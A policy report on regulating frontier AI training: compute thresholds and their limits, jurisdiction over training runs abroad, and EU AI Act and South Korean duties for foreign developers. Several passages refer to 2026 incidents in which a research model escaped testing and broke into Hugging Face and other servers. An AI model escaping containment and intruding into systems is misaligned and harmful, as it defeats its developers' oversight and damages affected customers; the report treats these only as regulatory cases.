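Reasoning at the time of use is harder for thresholds to account for. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, and a model generally does better with more time. No training threshold captures this improvement. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models of its day at coding and mathematics, although it was almost certainly trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. They also ask whether hundreds of small models working together on one task are less dangerous than a single large one. Ansari compared the EU's rules, the revoked US order and Britain's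 emerging approach, and found that none imposes any duty based on the compute used to answer. Ansari still considers thresholds useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look.

The remaining weakness is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model inherits much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the compute. The Commission's rules do not count the compute used to train the larger model, and New York dropped distilled models from its law. The reason is that the larger model will usually have exceeded the threshold already, so a regulator should know about its developer. This works if the same company made both models, but badly if the small model's developer used another company's model or if the larger model was trained where the regulator has no authority.

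Developers can also deliberately keep a capable model below a compute threshold, so a law needs some way to cover such models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that, under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Illinois definition, by contrast, depends on compute alone.

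### How many models cross the lines

A compute threshold can also fail by covering too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning expected the world's total AI compute to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that, then divided this share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

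| Threshold | Released models above it, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP (American states, South Korea) | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The April 2025 counts come from Epoch AI and are now 20 months old, so both numbers will have risen. Maldonado cites a separate Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. That projection is close to Kumar and Manning's, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's data.

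California's higher threshold is losing its selectivity faster than the EU's. The EU's threshold covered about 15 times as many models as California's in April 2025, but under the median forecast it will cover only twice as many by the end of 2028. When the White House chose a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. According to Maldonado, the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025.

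These figures are not forecasts of how many models each law will cover. Kumar and Manning included models available only in China, which EU law would not reach. They left out products that other companies build by modifying a large model, and their database misses some models, especially smaller ones. They also counted only released models. California's law covers anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the line, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, so it can also apply to companies that don't release their models, which are important to include after the break-ins of 2026.

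One remedy is to set the threshold relative to the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning calculated that a rule for models within a factor of ten of that run would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This resembles the moving definition of a frontier model that Toner and Fist preferred. It keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it releases older models from supervision just as more people become able to build equally capable ones. Heim and Koessler accept good reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it. Reasons to raise it include falling costs, which bring smaller companies under the rule, and evidence that models of a given size turned out to be harmless.

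Some compute thresholds are easier to change than others. The European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation, and must do so when technological change makes it necessary. In California, the state's technology department may advise the legislature to redefine who is covered, according to a State Assembly analysis, but the legislature has to make the change. In South Korea, the Business Software Alliance expects a government working group set up in March 2026 to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right measure.

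### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the model as the trigger and regulate the company. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. (Ball later joined the White House's science and technology office. The paper gives the authors' own views.)

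Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drugs with banks. Nothing a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory makes that pill more dangerous, so it makes sense to approve each drug separately. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, so supervisors watch the bank. They think AI developers are more like banks, because some of the dangers they list have little to do with any one model, such as a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages the company's safety systems. A spending test would also need less revision than a compute test, since the list of companies spending a billion dollars changes more slowly than the technology.

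They reject using dangerous capabilities themselves as the trigger, an option close to what Maldonado recommends. A company that comes under regulation only when it discovers that its model is dangerous has a good reason not to test for danger. Heim and Koessler object on more practical grounds that capability tests come too late and are too hard to carry out to serve as a first filter. Both objections are weaker when a government does the testing itself, as Britain's AISI does.

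The newer American laws combine the two approaches. A developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer", and one with revenue above $500 million is a "large" frontier developer with heavier duties. The Illinois act also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a developer cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its research into a small subsidiary. Revenue is easier to audit than research spending, but it is a poor guide to danger when a new laboratory has raised several billion dollars from investors and has nothing on sale yet. Such a laboratory would have the lighter duties under a revenue test and the full duties under Ball and Ramakrishnan's test.

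South Korea combines its compute threshold with two judgements about the model, and all three conditions must hold. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that the government chose its criteria to cover as few companies as possible. In January 2026 South Korea believed that no existing model met them, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. Epoch AI had counted two models above 10^26 FLOP nine months earlier. The extra conditions may explain the difference, or Korean officials may have had different estimates. Outsiders can't easily tell which, and any country that regulates foreign training will face the same difficulty.

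### What a regulator abroad can see

Heim and Koessler say one advantage of compute is that outsiders can verify it. They have in mind cloud companies, which keep records of how much compute their customers use. The US government can demand those records from Microsoft or Oracle, but a country that imports AI systems usually cannot. Its regulator has to rely on the developer's report or a third party's estimate.

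Training compute is easy to estimate if the developer has published the size of the model and of its dataset. The European Commission estimated it for eight small models to justify a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, above which it generally treats a model as general-purpose. One of them has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. For two of the eight, the Commission instead started from the hours of chip time in the developer's documentation, and had to assume that the chips ran at 50% of their capacity.

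That assumption can hide a large error. The last model on the list has about a billion parameters and took 370,000 hours on H100 chips, from which the Commission calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The 6ND formula offers a check on this:

6.5 × 10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.1 × 10^14 tokens

In ordinary pretraining, the model would have used that much compute only if it had trained on about 110 trillion tokens, three times the largest dataset among the other seven. The chips may have run well below 50% utilization, or much of the work may have been something the formula leaves out, such as running a larger model to help train the small one. Two standard methods can give estimates that differ severalfold, even for a model whose developer has been unusually open.

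Developers of the leading commercial models usually publish neither number. An analyst then has to start from the cluster. Suppose that a foreign developer has 100,000 chips of the H100's speed, that the run lasted somewhere between 30 and 90 days, and that the chips did useful work at between 30% and 50% of their peak. The formula used earlier for the cluster gives these limits:

100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.3 × 30 days ≈ 8 × 10^25 FLOP

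100,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.5 × 90 days ≈ 4 × 10^26 FLOP

If half the chips were used for something else, the lower figure falls to 4 × 10^25, a tenth of the upper one. The analyst can be confident that the model is above the EU's threshold but cannot tell whether it is above California's.

Outside estimates are therefore good enough for models far from a threshold and nearly useless for models close to it. Frontier developers don't stay close to a fixed threshold for long, because the compute in the largest runs has been doubling about every six months, according to Heim and Koessler. They soon exceed it by so much that an error of a factor of two or three makes no difference. The doubtful cases are smaller or older models and those of developers some way behind the leaders. A threshold that moves with the largest run in the world would be much harder for a foreign regulator to apply, because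 the size of that run may be known only to the company that carried it out.

Even informed observers misjudge which models a compute threshold covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* put the state's threshold several orders of magnitude above current models, when Epoch AI had already estimated that two models exceeded it.

Self-reported figures are more precise but not necessarily more informative. Casper and colleagues give the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. They say this figure left out the cost of training R1, a more powerful DeepSeek model from which V3 had learned a good deal. They criticise the figure as too narrow but don't accuse the company of lying. They propose that developers file an itemised account that an auditor can check, with a reason for each estimate and exemption.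 An importing country could also ask for such an account, but it would need access to the company's records to check it.

Compute is useful to a host or home country because it can be estimated before training, when there is no model to test. A country that only imports models loses much of this advantage, because it will often hear of a foreign run only when the model is released. By then its experts, if it has any, can test the model directly, and the results will be better evidence of danger than a guess about the compute used to train it. The country can also count users in its territory, as South Korea already does to decide which foreign companies need a local representative. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users to find the most widely used models.

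A threshold can still be useful to a country when most training happens abroad, if developers have to report crossing it. In the EU, a developer whose model crosses the threshold, or is going to, must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can then argue that the model should not count. The Commission therefore does not have to discover the training run itself. But this depends on the developer having a reason to obey, such as wanting to sell in Europe or fearing fines that the Commission can collect.

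## How far can one country's law reach a training run in another?

A developer that receives an order from a foreign regulator may object that the regulator had no right to issue it, or ignore it. International law treats these as different problems. The American Law Institute's 1987 restatement of US foreign relations law, a standard reference, divides a state's authority into three powers: to make rules, to judge cases under them, and to enforce the results. A state can have one of these powers in a given matter without the others.

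Suppose an American company trains a model in Texas and offers it to customers in Chile. Chile's Congress could pass a law about model training in Texas. A Chilean court could probably hear a case against the company, at least if the company has an office or paying customers in Chile. But even with a good law and a clear judgment, a Chilean inspector could not enter the data centre without American permission.

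### Grounds for making rules about conduct abroad

Lawyers usually begin with the case of the *Lotus*, a French steamer that ran into a Turkish coal ship on the high seas in August 1926. Eight people from the Turkish ship died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a court convicted him. France objected that Turkey had no right to try a Frenchman for something he did on a French ship in international waters. The Permanent Court of International Justice decided for Turkey in 1927, on its president's casting vote after the judges split six to six.

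The court held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. But it also held that a state has wide discretion to apply its own laws, in its own courts, to things that happened elsewhere. France therefore had to show that a rule prohibited the prosecution, and it couldn't. Governments have since been more cautious than the judgment requires. A 1958 treaty barred states from prosecuting foreign officers over collisions like this one, and a state that regulates conduct abroad now usually cites a recognised link between itself and the conduct.

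Territory is the least controversial link. A state may regulate whatever happens within its borders, including an act that begins abroad and ends there. The judges in the *Lotus* case treated the Turkish ship as Turkish soil, so part of the offence had happened in Turkey. In the example, territory gives the United States authority over the training run, and Chile authority over the offer, the contracts with Chilean customers and whatever those customers do with the model.

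States may also regulate their own nationals abroad. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), an American living in France ignored orders to come home and testify in a criminal trial. The Supreme Court upheld his fines, which the government could collect from his property in the United States. On the same basis, the US government could regulate the developer in the example even if the company moved the run to Abu Dhabi. Chile could regulate a Chilean engineer on the company's staff in Texas, but that would give it little control over the run. American chip controls go further and cover some products that foreigners make abroad with American technology.

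The most disputed ground for jurisdiction is the effect of foreign conduct within a country. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, traces this doctrine to competition law. At first, competition laws covered only violations within the country. As cartels became international, American and European authorities began to prosecute them wherever the members had made their agreement, as long as it raised domestic prices. The leading American case is *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945). A Canadian company had joined a Swiss-based cartel that limited the supply of aluminium, and the court held that American law covered such agreements if the members meant to affect imports into the United States and succeeded. The EU's highest court accepted a version of the doctrine in 2017, in a case about the American chipmaker Intel's dealings with Lenovo, a Chinese computer company.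 Under that version, EU competition law applies to conduct that will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the Union.

A training run in Texas would have trouble meeting that test in Chile. The run itself only changes numbers on disks, and nobody in Chile is worse off until someone releases, steals or misuses the model. An accident like the break-ins of 2026 would meet the test more easily, because a model that breaks into a Chilean company's servers has an immediate effect there. But until such an accident happened, Chile could point only to the possibility of one.

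In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this difficulty in a law that the British government was then planning. They suggested that the law cover any developer, wherever based, whose models might cause Britain "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects". This wording omits immediacy, the part of the test that is hardest to meet for a training run, and so goes beyond what the EU's court has accepted. They meant the clause as a backstop. Britain would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it could, and keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency.

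A state may also act against foreigners abroad who threaten its security or basic functions, for example by forging its currency. The classic text, a draft convention that a group of scholars at Harvard published in 1935, would let a state punish foreigners for crimes against its security, territorial integrity or political independence, but not for acts that the law where they acted guaranteed them the liberty to do. Chile could invoke this ground against a developer that trained a model specifically to attack Chilean ministries. It would be a stretch to invoke it against a company building a commercial product that American law allows.

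### Enforcement from home

The ban on exercising power in another state's territory has held up much better than the rest of the *Lotus* judgment. A government needs the other state's consent to inspect a cluster, seize chips or force an engineer to testify there.

Even the United States often enforces its law abroad by working through companies. As Lancieri and colleagues recount, an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails it had stored in Europe. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires US-based companies to produce data in response to a warrant or subpoena, wherever they store it. The company fetches the data itself, so no agent has to enter a foreign building. This works for a home country because it can punish a company that refuses, a power Chile lacks over a company run from California.

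Nor could Chile's regulator normally take an unpaid fine to a court in Texas. "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825, and American courts still generally refuse to collect foreign fines. (They are much readier to enforce damages that a foreign court has awarded to a private person.)

Without American help, the regulator can use only what the company has in Chile, such as bank accounts, equipment, employees and customers. Brazil used several of these against the social network X in 2024, after X refused court orders to block certain accounts and closed its Brazilian office. The Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block X and took 18.35 million reais from the Brazilian accounts of X and of Starlink, another company controlled by Elon Musk. By October X had complied, paid its fines and named a local representative, and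 the court let it return. But X wanted to regain access to a country of more than 200 million people, and Chile is a much smaller market.

Lancieri and colleagues point out that a company can evade a country's rules more easily when it supplies a digital service from a distance than when its business depends on large physical assets in that country. AI developers can supply their services this way. Even a frontier data centre in Chile would give the Chilean regulator less leverage over the developer than it might seem to, because the developer would probably be renting it.

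A country may not collect fines quickly even from companies with assets there. Google, Meta and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, but the Irish data protection regulator has received barely €20 million of the about €4.5 billion in fines it has imposed overall, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court has to confirm each fine before the company owes anything. These figures are evidence of slow procedure rather than limited legal authority, but a developer deciding whether to obey will also consider the delay.

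### Clearview AI

Regulators have much less leverage over a company that has neither assets nor customers in their country. Clearview AI is an American company that sells facial recognition to police forces. It uses programs called crawlers to collect pictures of faces from the public internet, according to the summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). In May 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7.5 million for collecting images of UK residents and issued an enforcement notice, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

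The ICO acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law. Britain kept its own version of the law after leaving the EU. The GDPR covers a company based elsewhere if its use of personal data relates to monitoring how people in the territory behave. Clearview contested both the fine and the ICO's authority to impose it, and the courts considered the ICO's authority first.

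Clearview v ICO has now lasted more than three years. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* describes the first ruling, from October 2023. The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, found that Clearview was within the law's territorial scope. But it also found that the law's subject matter did not cover Clearview's activities, because the company worked for foreign state agencies, and that the ICO therefore had no jurisdiction.

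Two years later the Upper Tribunal set that decision aside. The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that, under the ruling, the company collecting the data need not be the one doing the monitoring. Clearview collected data that its clients could use for monitoring, so its work was "related to" that monitoring. The judges sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine should stand, according to RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026).

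Clearview appealed again. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports a three-day hearing in October 2026. Clearview claimed that the GDPR does not cover services to foreign states. Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case on the ICO's side, replied that only the states can claim that protection. According to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, Clearview also denied that it monitors anyone's behaviour and argued that an order to delete data could end its business. Almost four and a half years after the fine, lawyers were still arguing about whether the ICO had the power to impose it. Clearview does not have to pay while its appeals continue.

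Regulators in continental Europe have imposed more than €95 million in penalties on Clearview. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, France added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, arguing that regulators had found no way to enforce their fines and bans. The Czech journalist Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces"), calls the case a test of Europe's tools for enforcing the GDPR and writes that it is not going well so far.

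Unlike Clearview, the large AI developers have European offices and millions of European users, and would lose revenue if they ignored a regulator. Clearview is a better guide to how a developer might behave if it sold nothing in the country, or had already decided to leave. Still, lawmakers could use the Upper Tribunal's reasoning to write a statute that covers any developer whose training "relates to" an AI service in the country, even if a different company provides that service.

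### Getty Images v Stability AI

A training run abroad has already led to a copyright dispute. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023, alleging that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave the High Court's main ruling, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, on November 4, 2025.

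Getty's main claim was that Stability had infringed its copyright by copying its pictures to train a model. To train such a model, a developer downloads the pictures, stores them and loads temporary copies into the chips' memory. Under British law, making these copies without permission can infringe copyright, but only if it happens in the United Kingdom. Stability had always maintained that it trained the model on a cluster of Amazon's computers outside the country. Getty pursued the claim through the trial and abandoned it just before closing submissions, conceding that there was no evidence of training in Britain.

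The judge therefore never ruled on whether the training was lawful. In a follow-up ruling in December, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), she formally dismissed the claim but insisted that the order record how Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided the point. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes her as writing that Getty might be able to bring such a case where the training took place.

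Stability is an English company, so Britain could have regulated its conduct abroad on the basis of nationality. The claim against it failed because copyright law does not use that basis. Lancieri and colleagues describe a similar outcome with Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where fair use protected it, and avoided liability in the EU even though people there could use the service.

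Getty's remaining copyright claim was about importing the model. British law forbids businesses to import an article they know, or have reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". An article made abroad counts as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights of Stable Diffusion were an infringing copy. Stability replied that an article has to be a physical object, and that the weights could not be a copy of any photograph because they contained none.

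The judge rejected Stability's first argument. People now store copies in the cloud, and she saw no reason why Parliament would have wanted to exclude electronic copies. But she accepted the second argument. An earlier court had found that a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second in which it held copied data. The weights had never held a copy, and Getty did not claim that they had. An expert witness used file sizes to show that the weights could not be storing all the training pictures. The dataset takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, roughly 64,000 times as much as the 3.44 gigabytes of the first versions' weights. In the judge's view, the weights were not a copy of the photographs just because they were the product of patterns learned from them.

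In case a higher court disagreed, she also decided what would count as importing a model. Downloading the weights to a computer in Britain would count, and people had done so many times, perhaps millions. Using the model through Stability's website would not count, because the weights stayed on servers abroad and only the pictures reached the user. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that even if Getty won its appeal, Stability could presumably avoid the law by offering only the hosted version.

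The judge allowed Getty to appeal because the question was new and important, and reasonable lawyers could differ on it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026. A victory there would make British copyright law apply to some training abroad, but only when the model's weights are downloaded into Britain, and customers of most frontier models never receive the weights. To cover those models, a legislature has to regulate the service that developers offer to people in the country instead of the import of an article.

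### Banning a training run, or setting terms for a sale

Chile could pass a law requiring anyone in the world to get a Chilean licence before training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Or it could require anyone offering such a model to customers in Chile to first disclose how the developer trained, tested and secured it.

Chile would have to justify the worldwide ban by a training run's effects in Chile or by the need to protect the state, and neither basis fits an ordinary run well. The ban would also forbid runs in Texas that Texas and the United States permit. If other countries passed similar laws, a developer would need a licence from each of them, and any one could block a run that all the others had approved. Lancieri and colleagues mention such conflicting duties when they explain why laws that cover conduct abroad remain the exception. Chile also could not stop the run if the developer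 ignored the ban.

The condition of sale rests on Chile's authority over its own territory, because it applies to offers made there. A developer that refuses to disclose anything can carry on training, but it must give up its Chilean customers. Chile can enforce the condition without sending inspectors abroad, by barring the sale or fining a company that sells without permission. A developer can also satisfy several countries at once, since filing a report with Chile doesn't prevent it from filing another with the EU. The EU's AI Act relies largely on this approach. Caputo and colleagues recommend designing domestic laws with their effects abroad in mind, because such laws can influence foreign developers without necessarily raising hard questions of extraterritoriality.

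Courts have upheld conditions of this kind in other fields. The EU once required airlines that used its airports to hold emission permits for entire flights, including the hours over the Atlantic. American airlines sued, and in 2011 the EU's highest court upheld the rule, reasoning that it applied only to aircraft that chose to land in or take off from the Union. (After protests from foreign governments, the EU nevertheless suspended the rule for flights to and from countries outside Europe.)

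World Trade Organization (WTO) judges took a similar view of American rules on shrimp. The United States had banned shrimp from countries that did not require their fishing boats to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country could, in principle, make access to its market depend on how foreigners produced the goods, but found that the United States had applied its rules rigidly and unfairly. In 2001 the Appellate Body upheld a more flexible version. The case is only an analogy for AI, since shrimp are goods and access to a hosted model would probably count as a service, which comes under a separate trade agreement.

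The judges in the shrimp case also noted that the turtles migrate through American waters, which gave the United States its own interest in protecting them. A Chilean rule would need a comparable link. The link is close if Chile asks about the model on sale, but weaker if it asks about models the developer uses only internally, even though one such model did most of the damage in OpenAI's 2026 break-in. If Chile admitted only companies that never train models above a certain size anywhere, it would be using market access to impose a worldwide ban, which would have most of the legal weaknesses of a direct ban.

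Chile cannot go to Texas to check whether a developer's disclosures are true. But it can require an independent auditor's report before allowing a sale in Chile, and it can punish a false statement to its regulator as an offence committed there. Neither measure gives Chile any information about a developer that offers nothing in the country.

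## What do the EU and South Korea require of models trained elsewhere?

The European Union and South Korea host few of the largest training runs, but both have laws that impose duties on foreign companies with very large models. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must meet these duties to sell their models in the EU, and one that ignores them risks losing a market of about 450 million people. South Korea's AI Basic Act claims authority over a wider range of conduct abroad but requires much less.

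### When the AI Act applies to a foreign developer

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based and wherever they train the model. A company does this when it first supplies the model there in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. An American company that trains a model in Texas and has no office in the EU is therefore covered if it offers a free chatbot that runs on the model to people in the EU.

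The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", roughly a risk of serious harm large enough to matter to the whole Union. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, reports that just 12 developers had made all the models above that threshold that Epoch AI knew of in June 2025. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers book their chips well in advance, so the Act's preamble expects them to know before training ends. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* tells them to send the notice when they know they are developing such a model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can therefore learn of a training run in Texas while it is under way.

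The AI Office can't refuse permission, because the notice is not an application. The Act's duties, including the notice, fall only on "providers", which it defines as those who develop a model and place it on the market. If the company wants the model only for its American customers, it doesn't have to notify the AI Office.

Before selling in the EU, the developer must also appoint an authorised representative there. The representative checks that the required documents exist, keeps a copy for ten years after release and answers the AI Office's questions. If it believes the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the regulator someone in its territory to deal with, which Britain lacked in the Clearview case. But the developer must pay any fines, and the representative may be a specialist firm that holds none of the developer's money.

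The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on August 2, 2026.

### Duties that look back to training

The Act doesn't tell the company how to train its model, but several of the duties require it to account for the training afterwards.

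| Duty | Models covered | What it asks about training or development |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, for the AI Office on request | All general-purpose models, except some open-source ones | The training process, the data, and the compute, time and energy used |
| Public summary of training content | All general-purpose models | The main sources of the data |
| Copyright policy | All general-purpose models | How the developer respects owners who have opted out |
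| Evaluations | Systemic risk only | Test results, including attempts to make the model misbehave |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Systemic risk only | Risks from the model's development as well as its sale and use |
| Reports of serious incidents | Systemic risk only | What happened and what the developer did about it |
| Cybersecurity | Systemic risk only | Protection of the model and the machines that hold it |

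The cybersecurity duty applies to data centres in Texas as well as Frankfurt. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The states define a catastrophe as dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage, while the EU also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

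The copyright duty deals with the problem that defeated Getty's training claim in London. European law lets companies copy works for analysis if they have lawful access to them and the owner has not reserved that right. The AI Act requires developers to have a policy for finding and respecting such reservations. Recital 106, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, extends this to every provider on the EU market "regardless of the jurisdiction" where the copying took place. Its stated purpose is to prevent anyone from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under looser rules elsewhere.

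Suppose a photographer in Lyon puts a machine-readable opt-out on her website, and a company in Texas copies her pictures anyway to train a model. American law may allow the copying, and European copyright law doesn't cover copying in Texas. The company could still breach the AI Act by selling the model in France. The photographer would get no damages, because the Commission enforces the duty and can only fine the company or restrict the model. The duty's application to training abroad also rests on a recital, which helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties. A developer could argue that the Act requires only a policy that follows European copyright law where that law applies.

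The public summaries started poorly. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that leading commercial developers had described their data only broadly, while open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed descriptions. The Commission could not yet fine anyone for inadequate summaries.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states the safety duties in a few lines and leaves the detail to a voluntary code, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires each company that signs to write a framework explaining how it assesses risks, how much risk it will accept, and what safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. The framework must take account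 of models the company is developing or using, as well as those it sells.

During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, for example after using a certain amount of compute. Before sale, it must carry out a full assessment, in which it lists the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

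The framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of its models has reached. A country without frontier developers may find this forecast more useful than documents about a finished model, because it leaves time to prepare. But the AI Office receives it in confidence, so the government of Chile or Kenya, for example, would not see it.

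The Code's deadlines are long compared with the time training takes. Suppose a company new to the Code commits the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example to a 10^26 FLOP run on Monday, March 1, 2027, and starts the same day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The run begins |
| March 15 | Last day to notify the Commission |
| March 30 | The run ends |
| April 12 | Last day to complete the framework, four weeks after the notice |
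| April 19 | Last day to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, five business days later |

The AI Office could receive the safety framework almost three weeks after pretraining ends. The framework must also be complete at least two weeks before the model goes on the EU market. A company with earlier models would already have a framework and would only need to update it.

The Code is stricter about accidents. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("The EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices"), OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face break-in.

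### Who signed

Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, although Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive proof. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that they do.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The European Commission says that "most of the relevant providers" have signed.

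No Chinese developers were on the first list of signatories, in August 2025. Some may have thought that European law did not apply to them. When Italy's privacy regulator questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. That case was about privacy, but a developer could make the same argument about the AI Act, though the argument would be weak if Europeans were using its chatbot.

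The Act is harder to apply to published weights. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer can clearly exclude the EU when it publishes a model. If a European company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties. A start-up in Lisbon could then have to document a training run in Hangzhou, knowing only what the developer published about it.

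### Models under test and models that nobody sells

Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption seems to cover most of the break-ins of 2026 and any model a developer keeps for itself.

Other parts of the Act support the opposite reading. Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties, requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development". Under the preamble, the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes if these are not essential to a product and affect nobody's rights, but models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". One way to reconcile these passages is to read the Act as holding a company responsible for the development of models it sells in the EU, but not covering models it never sells there. Under this reading, the Act would not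 cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

The Commission wants to go further. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces that report's quotations from an unnamed Commission official, who promises not to enforce the Act during testing but argues that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test as putting a model into service.

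Scannell's reading fits the wording better. As an exception, the Act does cover testing in real-world conditions, but *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that this means temporary trials outside the laboratory to gather data, with human participants and prior approval. OpenAI, by contrast, was trying to keep its models off the internet. The official's argument depends on harm within the EU, much like the effects doctrine in competition law, whereas the Act's clause on general-purpose models depends on sale.

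The Commission could argue more narrowly that the way a company contains its models during tests is evidence of how well it manages the risks of the models it sells. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell advanced models in Europe, so this argument would let the AI Office ask about the accidents without claiming authority over every experiment in California. It would not cover a developer that sells nothing in the EU. Even the official's broader theory would apply only after a model had escaped.

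### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office is small for this task. In June 2026 it had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if these are not enough. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the office has also opened a channel for employees of AI companies to report violations. This could matter a good deal because the main companies the office regulates are in California.

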